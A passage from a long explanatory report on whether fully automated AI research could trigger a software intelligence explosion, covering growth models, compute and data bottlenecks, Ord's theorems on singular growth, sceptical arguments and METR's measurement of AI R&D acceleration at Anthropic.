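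Even a perfect estimate from past data might not apply to fully automated research. Economists developed the Jones model for inputs and outputs that grow by a few per cent a year, but AI labour might grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. Taken literally, the model implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in an instant. Real researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative in which the current state of the software limits how much extra researchers can add, but its parameters are even harder to estimate.

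Ho and Whitfill conclude that better statistical analysis of the same data will not settle the matter, and they recommend experiments. For example, a company could randomly assign its researchers different compute budgets and compare how many improvements they find. This would avoid the problem that labour and compute have always grown together, but few organisations could afford to test ideas at the largest scale.

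### Several feedback loops at once

The condition r > 1 applies when AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition that also covers the period before full automation. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it affects, and give each arrow an elasticity. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total elasticity E is the sum of the strengths of all the loops. E must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself.

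In their baseline model there are two loops. In one, existing algorithms make new improvements easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find more improvements. The condition is

(direct effect of efficiency on improvement) + (effect of capability on improvement) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

The Jones model with AI researchers is a special case of this. The direct effect is 1 − β and the second loop contributes λ, so the total is 1 − β + λ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is above 1. Suppose instead that people still do some of the research, so that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds only half a per cent to effective research effort. The second loop then contributes 0.3, and the total falls to 0.9. Because this is below 1, progress does not sustain its own acceleration,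 even though r is still 1.5.

The same condition can also take the form of a product:

r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

In the example this is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is below the threshold. The last two factors together determine how much of a gain in efficiency comes back as extra research effort. With r at 1.5, at least two-thirds of the gain would have to come back. At Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1, research effort would have to grow more than proportionally to efficiency. That is possible if a more intelligent system contributes more to research than a less intelligent one, but measurements of past human research can't show whether it does.

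Feedback loops can also run through the economy. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under suitable assumptions, the contributions of these loops add to that of the software loop, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. If the software loop contributes 0.75, the economic loops would need to contribute more than 0.25. They would probably work more slowly than the software loop, and the explosion would no longer be one that happens with a fixed stock of chips.

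### How much of Thorstad's case remains

The threshold is an answer to Thorstad's argument, as he states it, that ideas become harder to find. In his fishing analogy, the fish become warier while the number of anglers stays the same. In automated research, however, each advance also enlarges the workforce. Declining research productivity does compound over many rounds, as he says, but so does workforce growth, and the outcome depends on which compounds faster. He treated it as a concession that some defenders of the hypothesis had included diminishing returns in their models, but a model can include them and still produce acceleration.

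Thorstad's complaint about evidence is harder to answer. Chalmers and Bostrom did not measure the returns to research, and the estimates others have since produced are too weak to meet a demand for extraordinary evidence. Two of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals include values below the threshold, and their correction for fixed compute moves every central estimate below it. But Thorstad's recommendation of "very low credence" does not follow either, because several estimates are close to 1 or above it, and the known errors bias them in both directions. On this evidence, nobody can say with confidence whether fully automated AI research would be above or below the threshold.

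Thorstad also asks for sustained growth, but an estimate of r describes returns only over the period its data cover. The 700-fold improvement since GPT-2 is between nine and ten doublings, made while companies were also adding staff and chips. In the table's accelerating case, progress becomes ten times as fast only after nearly 17 doublings with compute fixed, and r must stay at 1.5 throughout. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits. Nobody knows how much better algorithms could become before that happens.

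## Compute, data, chips and training time as limits

A software intelligence explosion would multiply the researchers but not the chips that run their experiments. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r therefore fall above or below 1 depending on how well researchers can replace computing power.

### When extra researchers add little

Suppose that every experiment takes one researcher and 1,000 chips for a week, and that a company has 1,000 researchers and a million chips. It can run 1,000 experiments a week. If it adds a million AI researchers but no chips, it still runs only 1,000, because all its chips are already in use. Economists call inputs like these *complements*. If the new researchers could predict which experiments would fail, their work would replace some of the computing, and the two inputs would be closer to *substitutes*.

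The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures where a process lies between these cases. If computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper compared with wages and companies respond by using 2 per cent more compute per researcher, σ is 2. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, and at zero they work only in fixed proportions. The standard formula for research effort F, with compute K, labour L and a weight γ on compute, is

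F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The table shows how much research effort rises when compute is fixed, with γ at two-thirds.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 15 | 38 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2.58 | 3.2 | 170 | 170,000 | none |

Whether σ is 0.9 or 1 hardly matters with ten times the researchers, but it makes a nearly sevenfold difference with a million times as many. Data from a period of modest change are therefore a weak guide to the effects of full automation.

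Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for a software intelligence explosion in each case. If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research must exceed 1, which is Ho and Whitfill's correction. If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, so progress keeps accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI. A low σ still allows a one-off jump in the pace of research, up to the limit in the last column.

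### Opposite answers from the same companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covered staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training. They then checked how compute per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

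In the first version, the inputs to research are labour and total research compute. The price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and companies responded by using far more compute per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

The second version replaces total compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. Frontier training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which they would not have done if they could easily have replaced it with staff. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that compute and staff must be used in fixed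 proportions.

| Data or method | σ with total compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024, when AI may have begun to help | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction for other influences on wages and compute | 2.77 | 0.13 |

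Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar, but the estimate of 0.89 is an exception. It is below 1, so by their conditions it would rule out a software explosion unless ideas were getting easier to find. However, its standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

The data on research compute are the weakest part of the study. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which only 10 per cent of R&D compute went on final training runs and the rest on experiments. A different ratio would matter only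 if it had changed over time, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The first version uses better data, but if total compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not change σ, and it changes σ completely. This is a reason to take the compute bottleneck seriously, though 27 observations cannot establish that the bottleneck exists.

### Getting more from the same chips

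In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute that experiments need. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at last year's level of capability, so both inputs to research grow and neither limits the other.

Whether this works depends on which experiments researchers need. If they need to test ideas near the frontier, the doubling benefits the frontier model too, so a test at a tenth of its scale takes as many chips as before. Whitfill and Wu assume this in their second version. They also include a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests to large models, but they hold it constant. If researchers can learn from tests at a thousandth of the frontier scale, they can run a thousand times as many as at full scale.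 AI researchers who kept getting better at extrapolating could therefore run more experiments without more chips. Chan and colleagues report that extrapolation from very small scales is already possible, but add that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at increasingly large scales.

### How much progress came from scale

One influential study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. The improvements they tested produced less than a tenfold gain in total. From other published work, they estimated that the improvements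 they had not tested were worth less than another tenfold. At small scale, they could therefore account for a gain of less than 100-fold, compared with the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold.

Most of the difference came from changes that help more as compute increases. The largest was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one piece at a time, to the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The other change was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the scale of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. These two changes made up 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

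Meanwhile, training compute for notable models was growing about fourfold a year. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore have come from a few old ideas that yielded larger gains as compute grew. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as efficiency growth of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If research effort tripled every year, the frontier figure gives an r of about 0.83, which is below the threshold even before correcting for fixed compute.

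These results cover only pretraining, so they leave out the gains from post-training. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation to 2023 is a long one. A company that stopped adding chips today would already have an enormous amount of compute, so it could still benefit from new ideas that need a lot of it. It would lose only the extra gains that existing ideas bring when compute grows.

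The transformer is an encouraging case for cheap experiments, because its advantage was visible in models that a university could afford to train, and so was the growth of that advantage with scale. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design to test, while researchers in 2017 had to pick it out from many others. Some ideas may also look useless until someone tries them on a large model.

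### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, want companies to test this directly. Companies could randomly assign compute budgets to researchers, and check how many algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. They also propose experiments that separate the gains from better algorithms from the gains from better training data. If most past gains came from data, Ho and Whitfill would think a software explosion less likely.

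Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions of the experiment. A company could run it with AI agents instead of human researchers, or ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Survey answers are only opinions, but if managers expected little from doubling either input alone and a great deal from doubling both, that would suggest that staff and compute are complements.

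### Data

Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Expert demonstrations, the other traditional source of training data, may also fall short, since people will struggle to demonstrate tasks that only a superhuman system can do.

In mathematics and coding, automatic checks already let models learn from their own attempts. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think that data from a system's own activity, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome the data shortage relatively smoothly. AI research is well suited to this approach because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether the result improved. In biology, the equivalent feedback may take months, be expensive and be too noisy to show what helped.

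A shortage of data need not stop the software loop, but it could confine the acceleration to narrow capabilities. A less favourable possibility for the loop is that agents learning from quick tests become best at the kind of research that matters least at large scale, because experiments give faster feedback the further they are from the frontier.

### Tasks that resist automation

A project takes at least as long as the tasks left to people, however quickly AI does the rest. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed this problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), one of two works that Cunningham and colleagues say underlie the economics of recursive self-improvement. In the paper's model, tasks are complements, so as machines make the automated tasks cheaper, those tasks make up a shrinking share of total cost, and growth comes to depend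 on the essential tasks that remain hard to improve.

The work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up the rest, but that work can shrink. If people do a tenth of the work and AI takes over half of what is left every year, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 20, 40 and then 80. Aghion, Jones and Jones found that when automation proceeds steadily, the economy can settle into constant growth. Automating every task needed to produce ideas can lead to an explosion, but a single essential task that cannot be automated can prevent one. How quickly AI takes over the last few tasks therefore matters more than the share it can do at any given moment.

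Nobody has good data on which parts of AI research will be automated last. One candidate is judgement about what to try, which automated researchers would also need in order to run fewer experiments. Weak judgement would therefore both leave work for people and waste compute.

### Training runs and work that has to happen in order

A major training run can take three months or more, and a company can't use the resulting model to build the next one until the run has finished. Chan and colleagues write that developers can shorten the wait by improving one model repeatedly through post-training, without starting again, or by using more efficient algorithms, which allow a model to reach a given level of capability with less training.

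Faster progress would also favour shorter training runs. Suppose efficiency triples every year, and compare a twelve-week run with a three-week run that starts nine weeks later on the same chips and ends on the same day. The short run has a quarter of the compute and its methods are only about 20 per cent better, so the long run produces the stronger model. If progress is ten times as fast, methods improve nearly sevenfold during those nine weeks, and the short run does better. Ord shows that growth could reach infinity only if training time fell to zero. Shorter runs don't achieve that, but runs of a few weeks could still let years of progress fit into months.

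Short runs don't help with steps that must follow one another. The economist Phil Trammell, whose alternative to the Jones model limits how much additional researchers can contribute, imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers there are, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before moving on to the next. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives two reasons why AI research is similar. First, experiments contain calculations that must wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more experiments at once without making any of them finish sooner. Second, a million researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's work and make use of each other's results.

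Trammell calls whatever helps with this "parallelization technology". An example is software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Three outcomes are possible after full automation:

- If this technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, it imposes no limit, and the usual threshold applies.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later.
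- If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continued acceleration.

Moving from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-off gain, since AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share their records instantly. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, and Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time to find when additional agents mostly repeat each other's work.

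### Loops that include hardware

All of these limits are tightest when the stock of chips is fixed, but that stock is growing quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown roughly tenfold a year, from a 1.5-fold improvement in hardware per dollar, a 2.5-fold rise in spending and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency. If hardware per dollar and spending stopped growing, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about 2.2 times as fast to maintain the present pace.

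Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and the equipment they use. A *software intelligence explosion* uses only the first loop, an *AI-technology explosion* the first two, and a *full-stack explosion* all three.

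Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These odds are judgements, but their order makes sense. Software research depends entirely on finding new ideas, whereas chip production can also grow by copying existing factories. Doubling all the inputs to chip production therefore at least doubles the output, and even modest improvements in the process can then turn steady growth into acceleration. In a review of growth theory, Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that fully automating production across the economy would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating R&D would speed up that rise but might not cause it alone.

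The feedback loop most likely to work is also the slowest, because it depends on building factories, which takes years. An explosion that relied on factories would give outsiders far more warning and require many suppliers to cooperate.

The loops can also accelerate progress together when neither would do so alone. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up further software improvement by 0.7 per cent and hardware improvement by 0.4 per cent, while a 1 per cent improvement in hardware speeds up hardware by 0.8 per cent and software by 0.3 per cent. Each technology's effect on itself is below the threshold of 1, but adding the cross-effects gives a combined strength of 1.1 (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these four numbers), so progress in both accelerates.

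Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, develop this idea for a network of research sectors and add the economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, with software research fully automated and only 5 per cent of the work automated in other sectors, growth reached infinity within six years. The result held despite bottlenecks as long as automation of the remaining tasks advanced fast enough, a condition close to the one that Aghion, Jones and Jones had found. The simulation required surprisingly little automation outside software. That finding is much more secure than the six-year figure, which depends on the same poorly measured returns to research as the software-only estimates.

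### Naam's sceptical case

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) concludes that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that impressive gains on AI measures bring sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing down.

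Naam refers to a model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own estimate of the gap is much smaller. They measure capability with Epoch's index, on which doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double effective research effort, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Using AI engineers' reports of their own productivity, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised it by around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency would multiply effective research effort by about 1.5 rather than 2, making the loop roughly 60 per cent as strong as it needs to be.

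If the threshold is the same, Naam's figure implies that each point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent. The true figure could be that low because people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them, and an engineer who writes code twice as fast doesn't double the speed of a company's research if experiments are the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues call their own calculation very rough.

The best answer to Naam is that the strength of the loop is changing. Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that the return to capability has been rising, and both estimates describe a period in which people still did much of the research. Each improvement in AI adds less while people are a bottleneck than it would once they no longer were. A loop with a fifth of the required strength today could therefore cross the threshold as the last tasks were automated, but only if compute did not become the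 bottleneck instead. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate suggests that compute would not become the bottleneck, but their second suggests that it would.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, concedes part of Naam's point about real work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that present models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn, and that it is naive to expect them to automate white-collar jobs in their current form. If that is the main obstacle, the loop could strengthen abruptly once someone finds a way for models to keep learning while they work. Naam accepts that a breakthrough could change his assessment, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

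Naam's argument is also mainly about whether progress would run away, so it is compatible with a great deal of progress. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, wrote in his introduction that AI would probably be strongly superhuman in most or all respects before long, with or without an explosion. By November he had come to doubt that the explosion was the right thing to argue about, as he explains in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026). But it matters to anyone who has to prepare for such systems whether limits on chips and data, and the tasks that still need humans, spread the systems' arrival over ten years or one.

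## The shape of the growth curve

How fast an explosion would be depends on the shape of its growth curve. Most of the models described so far share the form that Moravec used, in which the rate of improvement depends on the present level of capability or efficiency, A, raised to a power p:

dA/dt = kA^p

In this equation, growth is either at most exponential or becomes infinite on a definite date. Ord argues that the choice of formula hides a third possibility, growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, and that a real feedback loop would probably produce this kind of growth.

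### Between exponential and infinite growth

Ord's simplest example is dA/dt = A log A, the logarithmic feedback that Kurzweil favoured. The logarithm of a number roughly measures how many digits it has, and here log A itself grows exponentially. Suppose A starts at 10 and log A doubles every year. A reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10¹⁶ after four. A eventually overtakes every exponential, but it is finite on every date. If p were 2 and A also grew from 10 to 100 in the first year, it would reach infinity about six weeks after that year ended.

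A simple test separates the two cases. If A improves at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

As long as f(A) stays positive, A reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if this total is finite. The table applies the test to four speeds, with A starting at 10.

| Speed f(A) | Time to 1 million | Time to 10¹⁰⁰ | Time to infinity |
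|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.5 | 228 | never |
| A log A | 1.8 | 4.6 | never |
| A (log A)² | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| A² | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

One extra logarithm separates the second row from the third, so the zone between exponential and infinite growth is narrow in equations of this kind. Growth might fall in this zone if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's output rose with the logarithm of that number because they learned a little from each other. But if they also got in each other's way, or if ideas became harder to find, growth could easily drop below the zone. Ord says that the possibility would be little more than a footnote if nothing else widened the zone.

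Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two types of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at all times, while in a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. They read Kurzweil as predicting the first and Vinge the second. Trammell and Korinek use the same labels in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*.

A Type I explosion can arise without a finely tuned formula. In one of Aghion and colleagues' examples, machines make all goods, including more machines, while technology keeps improving at its old pace. Suppose technology improves by 2 per cent a year, people save a fifth of output, and each unit of capital initially produces a quarter of a unit of output a year. Ignoring wear and tear, output at first grows by 7 per cent a year. After 35 years, technology has doubled and output grows by 12 per cent a year. After 70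 years, it grows by 22 per cent a year. The growth rate has no upper limit, but it never becomes infinite because technology improves at a constant rate. If machines also take over the search for ideas, and existing ideas make new ones easier to find, the result is a Type II explosion.

### Loops that take time

The equations so far treat feedback as instantaneous, so that each tiny gain speeds up the next one at once. Real feedback comes in steps. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to come back, and the howl gets louder in jumps of that length. An AI company has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put the system to work on the next improvement, which may take months. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the *generation time*. If A_n is the level after n trips,

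A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)

If each generation adds f(A) = A² to the capability level A, starting from A = 2, the level rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. The continuous equation dA/dt = A², with the same start and time measured in generations, reaches infinity after half a generation. With steps of fixed length, the level stays finite, because only a finite number of generations fit in before any date and each adds a finite amount. This is true however large the gains are, and even if the generation time varies, as long as it never falls below some positive minimum.

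In this example, the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays the same. A falling doubling time therefore shows that growth is faster than exponential, but not that it will reach infinity in a finite time.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for the Jones model in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. In their version, AI labour depends on how efficient software was a fixed time earlier, because developers need that long to deploy an improvement. Any fixed delay, however short, removes the infinity. The table uses their equation with Chan and colleagues' central values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and starts with efficiency improving at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months.

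| Efficiency compared with the start | No delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1,000 times | 15.5 months | 33 months |
| 1 million times | 16.6 months | 43 months |
| Infinity | 16.7 months | never |

The delay more than doubles the time to a thousandfold gain, so it matters long before infinity becomes an issue. The delayed curve is still extremely steep, and in the long run the logarithm of efficiency doubles about every 6.4 months. Li and colleagues offer these values, including the doubtful λ, only as an illustration. The proof also assumes that there is no instantaneous feedback alongside the delayed feedback.

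### Loops that get shorter

Better AI might shorten the loop as well as improving what comes out of it. Ord's main theorem covers this case. It states that growth reaches infinity on a definite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times, added together for ever, have a finite sum.
- The gains, added together for ever, have no limit.

Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how anyone could complete infinitely many steps in a finite time. If this condition fails, only finitely many gains happen before any given date. If the second fails, even infinitely many gains leave A below some fixed level. Doublings that take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on meet both conditions.

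Two of Ord's examples show that meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for narrowly failing the other. In the first, the loops last 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and each loop multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 8, 2,048 and then, after about two years and one month, a number with 620 digits. But A never reaches infinity, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no finite sum. In the second example, the loops shorten very slightly faster, with the nth lasting 1/n^1.01 years, and the nth loop adds only 1/n to A. A reaches infinity after about 100.6 years, because the loop times add up to that total and the gains add up without limit.

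The slope of a curve is its rise divided by its run, and only a run that shrinks to zero can make the slope infinite in finite time. Ord concludes that singular growth depends much more on shortening each pass through the loop than on increasing the gain from each pass. He is right about infinity, but the examples also show that infinity may matter little. After a hundred years, the process that is about to become infinite has added only a little over 500 to its starting level, while the other process passed that level in less than two years. The process that never becomes infinite is therefore a far greater concern for anyone worried about sudden change. Ord also warns that classifying curves by their eventual behavior may not carry over neatly to a world in which all growth eventually stops.

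### Floors, phases and ceilings

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that could improve AI differ enormously in length. Replacing the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades, improving pretraining takes months, and an agent can rewrite its own *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But the fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. A model that only redesigned its scaffold would probably make some gains and then stop improving. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that an instantaneous loop would again imply infinite growth in finite time. But it is a judgement about engineering, and Ord doesn't estimate how short the slower loops could become.

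If each loop has a minimum time, he expects an explosion to pass through four phases. The table shows a hypothetical case in which people have been doubling efficiency every nine months. Once AI contributes, each loop still doubles efficiency but takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, until loops reach a minimum of one month. Efficiency can rise at most a millionfold.

| Phase | Length of each loop | Efficiency at the end | Duration |
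|---|---|---|---|
| Human-paced exponential growth | 9 months | 1 | already under way |
| Acceleration | 9 months, falling to just over 1 | 1,000 times | 40 months |
| Machine-paced exponential growth | 1 month | near the ceiling | less than 10 months |
| Levelling off | 1 month, with ever smaller gains | 1 million times | no definite end |

Without the floor or the ceiling, efficiency in this process would become infinite in month 45. With the floor, efficiency in that month is about 16,000 times its starting level. A hyperbola fitted to the first three years would match them very well, but growth would stop following it soon afterwards.

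The third phase is exponential only because Ord assumes that every loop adds the same percentage. If each loop added the same absolute amount, growth would become linear. In the Jones model with a fixed delay, the percentage rises from loop to loop if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. Ord finds constant percentages quite plausible, but in this model they require r to equal 1, so the returns to research still matter after the loop has become as short as it can.

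The last phase depends on what stops the rise, and Ord lists several candidates:

- *Intelligence itself.* Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- *Resources.* The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
- *The type of hardware.* The best possible silicon chip may be far from the physical limits of computing.
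- *The type of algorithm.* The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible use of the same chips.
- *Training data.* Some skills depend on information that nobody has written down.
- *The starting point.* The first system's own limitations may stall the process before any of these apply.

Writers who assume that an explosion runs to the first of these limits often treat its product as practically omniscient. If one of the other limits is reached before it, a later explosion on different hardware or with a different kind of algorithm could go further. The power-law models don't include these limits. In the Jones model, rising difficulty slows progress but never stops it, so a ceiling requires an extra term in the equation. In the simplest version, that term reduces the growth rate by 1 per cent when A is a hundredth of the way to the ceiling and by half when A is halfway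 there, so early data would hardly reveal it.

The economy could level off even if intelligence did not, because the essential tasks that are hardest to improve would limit it. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved modestly and face thermodynamic limits. A superintelligence that found much better ways to do physical work could relax this constraint, except where a law of nature imposes it.

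### What early measurements can show

Suppose a measure of AI progress grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow faster than exponentially, rising about 310-fold in a year, but would still be finite on every later date. Under the usual power-law equation, by contrast, faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity in a finite time.

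Returns measured over a limited range can't settle whether there will be an explosion either. The time to reach infinity is the sum of the times spent at every level, including levels nobody has reached, and a process could have high returns up to a million times today's efficiency and low returns beyond it, or the reverse. Ord accepts that an elasticity above 1 is some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 some evidence against. He would also look at how the elasticity is changing and how far generation times could fall. He suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times for pretraining and for post-training on checkable problems.

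Telling two growth curves apart can take a long time even when both are fully specified. Li and colleagues imagine improvements that arrive at random, each multiplying efficiency by the same factor. An observer must decide whether they are arriving at a steady rate, as in exponential growth, or ever more often, as in an explosion without delays. The observer sees every improvement, knows the initial rate and exactly how fast it would rise in an explosion, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of error either way.

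| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to see them | Average time left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If progress consists of many small gains, the observer can recognise the explosion with most of the time still to run, but if it consists of a few breakthroughs, the explosion is nearly over by the time the observer recognises it. Real observers would probably need longer, because they see papers and product releases and don't know the initial rate. They also have evidence that the model leaves out, such as how much of a company's research its AI systems are doing, which may be more useful than any curve.

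### Large speed-ups without an infinity, and better minds

Progress can be too fast to manage even if it never becomes infinite. Ord gives the example of a constant tenfold speed-up, which leaves the shape of the curve unchanged but produces a decade's worth of progress every year. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. He still finds one credible, and he thinks the possible speed-ups are enough to make self-improvement one of the biggest issues in AI.

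His theorem holds whatever A measures, but the economic models describe what Ord calls a *labour explosion*, in which AI researchers become more numerous but no more able. Even if a company somehow had infinitely many of these researchers, they might still be worse than humans at tasks where no program can check the quality of the work.

These models leave out better minds, and how much that matters depends on what AI progress requires. In the July 2026 interview, Ord contrasted hill climbing, in which researchers make many small changes and keep those that help, with rare creative ideas such as building AI out of neural networks. He thought that current models might manage hill climbing but had not yet shown that they could come up with the rare ideas. In September, as Li and colleagues report, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite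 time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Solving a problem that people had posed is different from inventing a new field, but the proof makes it harder to believe that AI is limited to hill climbing. If the next large advance in AI needs a rare creative idea, adding a million researchers of the present kind may not bring it any closer, while one slightly better researcher might find it.

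## What has been measured inside AI companies

The growth models depend on figures that AI companies usually keep private, such as how fast their algorithms improve and how much of the research their own systems do. Some of these figures became public in the second half of 2026. The most detailed source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It estimates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving than they used to, and how much of the change is due to AI.

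### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and put in the hours of two or three full-time employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The data included scores for unreleased models, which METR did not ask to try itself (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Anthropic could turn down individual requests for information.

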